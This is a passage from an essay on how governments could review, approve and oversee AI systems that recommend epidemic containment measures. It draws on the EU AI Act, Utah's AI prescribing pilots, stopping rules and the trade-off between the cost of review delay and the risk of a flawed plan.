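The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it probably doesn't cover a lockdown planner as a high-risk system. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply to uses listed in Annex III. As adopted in 2024, the list includes systems for prioritising emergency calls, and systems that authorities use to assess the health risk posed by a person entering a member state. A successor to Eva might therefore qualify, although Eva scored groups of travellers rather than individuals. The list doesn't mention systems that recommend restrictions for a whole population, which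 affect far more people.

Those rules also do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. A European government that wants a containment plan to have the Act's protections, such as automatic logs and trained human overseers, would have to adopt them voluntarily.

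### Independent review

Neither the developer nor the ministry that commissioned the plan should review it, because both have reasons to want it approved. The reviewers need the software, the data and the full record of tests, including failed ones. They also need some power over whether the plan is used.

A dispute in Utah shows what happens without that power. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which had authorised the pilot, declined because it judged the system to be operating safely. The office may have been right, since the incidents it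 reported posed at most minor-to-moderate risk and physicians were overseeing that phase. But the incident reports came from Doctronic's own analyses, and the office ruled on an objection to a pilot it had itself authorised. A third body should settle any such dispute over a containment plan within a fixed number of hours.

Reviewers have to check the plan's data as well as its model. In August 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* that AI could gather scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review. It called the research exploratory and said human oversight was essential before such tools were used in real surveillance. The Centre's July report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes language models that extract facts from outbreak reports and summarise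 them. It lists invented facts and slow updating among the models' weaknesses. Both publications are about finding and summarising outbreak information, so they provide no evidence about whether human oversight would improve a containment plan.

In an earlier test at the centre, described in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with experts' labels on 171 samples from a database of epidemic events. Llama 3 70B, one of the models in their system, had a precision of 76% for disease names, so roughly a quarter of the names it supplied were wrong. The experts hadn't labelled death counts, so the team couldn't check them and assumed they would be about as accurate as the case counts. A plan that gives deaths a large weight needs better evidence than this assumption.

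### A named official who gives reasons

One person should be responsible for each decision to adopt, change or continue a plan. For compulsory restrictions, that person should normally be a minister who answers to a legislature and has a deputy available at any hour. After the Stanford vaccine protest, a manager could blame "our algorithm" partly because no single person had publicly taken responsibility for the vaccine priority list.

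The official's published reasons should state the aim, the less restrictive options considered and why they would fail, and how uncertain the predictions are. Saying that the program recommended the plan provides none of this information. A language model can draft the reasons, but the official has to be able to defend them under questioning without the model.

The official should have to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. If only rejections require an explanation, accepting becomes easier, especially when time is short and cases are rising. Ministers already have an incentive to accept, because they will take all the blame for a bad month if they overruled the program but can put some of it on the program if they followed it.

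### Limits, stopping rules and a fallback

Each restriction should expire on a set date unless the official makes a new decision to keep it. An expiry date prevents a plan from continuing through inattention, but it doesn't ensure a serious review. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. At the first review, in September 2020, members had 90 minutes for debate and could only accept or reject them all together. Members voted 330 to 24 to keep them. A vote on each power would have come closer to the individual assessment that the Siracusa Principles require.

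The plan should also apply only where the evidence supports it. If the reviewers tested it only on cities, a rural province shouldn't have to follow it just because a single national order is easier to write.

Officials should decide in advance which results would make them stop using the plan. Suppose they compare weekly hospital admissions with the plan's predicted range, which is meant to contain 95% of outcomes. Even if the plan is working, admissions will exceed the top of the range in about one week in 40. Over 12 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Stopping only after two high weeks in a row reduces this to less than 1% if weekly errors are independent, which is an optimistic assumption. But during the extra week, an epidemic that doubles every 12 days grows by half, and one that doubles every three days grows fivefold. A fast epidemic therefore needs a more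 sensitive rule, even though that means more false alarms.

The rule also depends on accurate ranges. If the 95% ranges contained only 68% of outcomes, as *EpiWorld*'s did, and the misses split evenly between high and low, a rule based on a single week above the range would trigger by chance in 88% of 12-week periods, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

Stopping rules should cover harms that the plan's goal leaves out, such as cancelled operations, missed school days and households without income. They should not rely on figures that the plan can change without slowing the epidemic, such as reported cases when the plan also controls testing. An agency outside the health ministry should collect the figures, since the ministry will want the plan to succeed.

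When a rule triggers a switch from the main plan, the government needs a fallback ready to use. A simple threshold rule based on hospital beds may be enough if staff have practised switching to it. Testers should start their tests of the fallback from the conditions in which the main plan fails, because a fallback that works when 0.1% of people are infectious may be too slow if the failed plan has let that figure reach 2%.

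### Records for appeals and inquiries

A shopkeeper who has to close needs to know which rule applied, which figures triggered it and how to appeal. Appeals have to be quick, because a ruling three months after a four-week closure can only provide compensation. Most appeals would concern individual cases, such as a carer who has to cross a district boundary, so officials should be able to grant exemptions without suspending the whole plan.

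A later inquiry needs the exact software version, the data as they stood on the day, every recommendation, the reviewers' objections, and the official's reasons for following or rejecting each recommendation. If the government keeps only the final order, investigators can't tell whether the program's advice was bad or the official ignored good advice. The purchasing contract should give courts and inquiries access to the software, because a supplier may otherwise refuse, citing commercial secrecy.

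### What Utah's acne pilot can teach

A second pilot in Utah relaxes human oversight in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved Nolla Health's system to prescribe acne treatments. The company describes the stages in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
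|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Not given |

The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the company sends the state monthly reports and that members of the medical licensing board helped develop the pilot. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

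Each patient in the pilot is a separate test, so if the system prescribes the wrong cream to one, physicians can correct the mistake before it affects the next. The first hundred people infected under a national containment plan aren't separate tests, because they all live under the same decision and may have infected one another. A plan that sets restrictions once a week would take nearly two years to make a hundred decisions, and each decision would affect the conditions for the next.

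Physicians can also compare an acne prescription with accepted practice, but nobody knows the right level of restriction for a given week. Requiring that no serious adverse events occur would be useless in a deadly epidemic, because people will die under even the best plan. Officials would have to ask whether more people died than would have died under the fallback, and nobody can observe that directly.

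Even for an acne treatment, testing on a hundred patients provides limited reassurance. If 3% of patients suffered a serious side effect, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first hundred.

Other parts of the arrangement transfer better. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months, covers only the services in the company's proposal and isn't a state endorsement. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and state-vetted auditors can examine its data. A government could write each of these conditions into a contract for a containment planner.

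It could also expand the program's authority in stages by type of decision instead of by number of cases. The program might first allocate tests or mobile clinics, where mistakes are small and results arrive quickly, as they did with Eva. It might then recommend mild restrictions in a few districts, and later stricter ones. Officials could eventually review only a sample of the test allocations afterwards, as in Utah's third stage. An official should still decide on every compulsory restriction, because a wrong one affects everybody at once.

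### The cost of waiting

All these checks take time, and in a fast epidemic the delay could kill more people than a flawed plan. If cases double every three days, a 14-day review ends with about 25 times as many new cases per day as when it began, because 2^(14/3) is about 25. If strict measures then halve daily cases every two weeks, they take about 65 days to return to their starting level. The review would also cancel the benefit of faster detection, since it lasts almost three times as long as the five days that ICT&health reported WHO's African region has saved in detecting outbreaks.

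But the figure of 25 assumes that the government does nothing during the review. If a fallback plan slows the doubling time to 12 days, cases rise only 2.2-fold in the same two weeks. If it holds R at 1, they don't rise. The harm from delaying a new plan for review is the difference in outcomes between that plan and the fallback over those two weeks. If the new plan is only slightly better than a well-tuned threshold rule, this harm is small.

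The objection is much stronger when the fallback can't control the disease. A government might then reasonably try a plan with little evidence behind it. But a pathogen that the usual measures can't control will probably also differ from the ones the program was trained on, so the program's advice would be less reliable.

Governments can do most of the review between epidemics. They can settle the goals, forbidden measures, legal powers, data feeds and stopping rules before anyone knows which pathogen comes next. They can also approve the software for a stated range of conditions, such as a starting R between 1.5 and 4 and a disease that mainly endangers older people. In an outbreak, reviewers would check whether the new disease falls within that range and whether the current data are sound. If the disease falls outside the range, the approval shouldn't apply. If the check takes two days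 instead of 14, cases rise 1.6-fold instead of 25-fold during it, at the faster doubling rate.

A project that has just begun could include such a review. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *€8 million Horizon Europe grant to launch next-generation initiative* describes a three-year programme, led by the University of Oxford in partnership with WHO, to develop and deploy AI for detecting, predicting and responding to pandemics. The programme has enough time to appoint outside reviewers and let them try to break the system before anyone depends on it.

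Governments can also start with measures they can withdraw quickly. Having office staff work from home for two weeks is easier to undo than closing a border or culling a herd. But a legally reversible measure can still do lasting damage. For example, a restaurant that goes bankrupt under a closure order won't reopen when the order ends. Relaxing restrictions isn't fully reversible either, since governments can reimpose them but can't undo the infections that occurred in between.

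A rough calculation shows how the evidence required should depend on the possible harm. Let p be the chance that a plan has a serious flaw and c the chance that a review would catch it. Let H be the number of extra deaths if the government used the flawed plan, and D the number of extra deaths from delaying a sound one. The review saves more lives than it costs if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × D

Suppose H is 800, D is 100 and the review would catch half of all serious flaws. The review is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 20%, which is easy to believe of a plan tested only in its own simulator. If the government starts with mild measures and watches the results closely, a flaw might cause only 100 deaths before anyone stops the plan. The threshold then rises to 67%, so it would usually be better to start at once while the review continues. Nobody will know these quantities precisely,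 and deaths are not the only harm. But writing down estimates makes both sides state how much harm they think waiting or a mistake could do.

### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval achieves little if the official has ten minutes, no alternative plan and only the developer's summary to read. Automation bias makes this worse, but even a sceptical official can't act on doubts that nobody has time to investigate. In Greece, the national taskforce and the prime minister's office considered Eva's proposals for border rules separately. A second review like this helps only if the two bodies have different information or expertise, and otherwise just delays the decision.

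An official who approves 50 recommendations in a row may be careless or may have received 50 good ones. Trainers could test this with an exercise that mixes ten flawed recommendations into a set of sound ones. They could produce the flawed ones by, for example, entering a week of missing test results into the program as zeros. If officials catch only three of the ten, their approval provides little protection during an outbreak, whatever the law requires of them.

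The official needs a technical team, independent of the developer, to catch the rest. The team should be able to rerun the plan in its own simulator within a day or two, since a team that takes a fortnight can't influence a weekly decision. The ministry shouldn't control the team's budget or be able to keep its findings secret. The team should also be able to suspend a plan for a short, fixed period while the fallback applies, after which the minister would have to publicly overrule the team or accept its objection. This prevents the minister from quietly overriding the team, and an unelected team from blocking a plan indefinitely.

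Few health agencies could assemble such a team today. Harrison and Evans (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for accounts of AI in everyday public-health work, excluding outbreaks, in high-income countries. They found only eight, which covered chatbots, symptom checkers, evidence summaries and one forecast of demand for services. Most of these accounts didn't robustly evaluate whether the tools worked. Agencies may be using AI without publishing anything about it, but reviewers in neighbouring countries can't learn from that experience.

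Smaller countries could share a review team, much as modelling groups share forecasting hubs. The team could examine the software and maintain the independent simulators, while each country kept its own experts on schools, hospitals and local law. The team would need continuous funding, because specialists hired after an outbreak begins would spend the first weeks learning how the system works.
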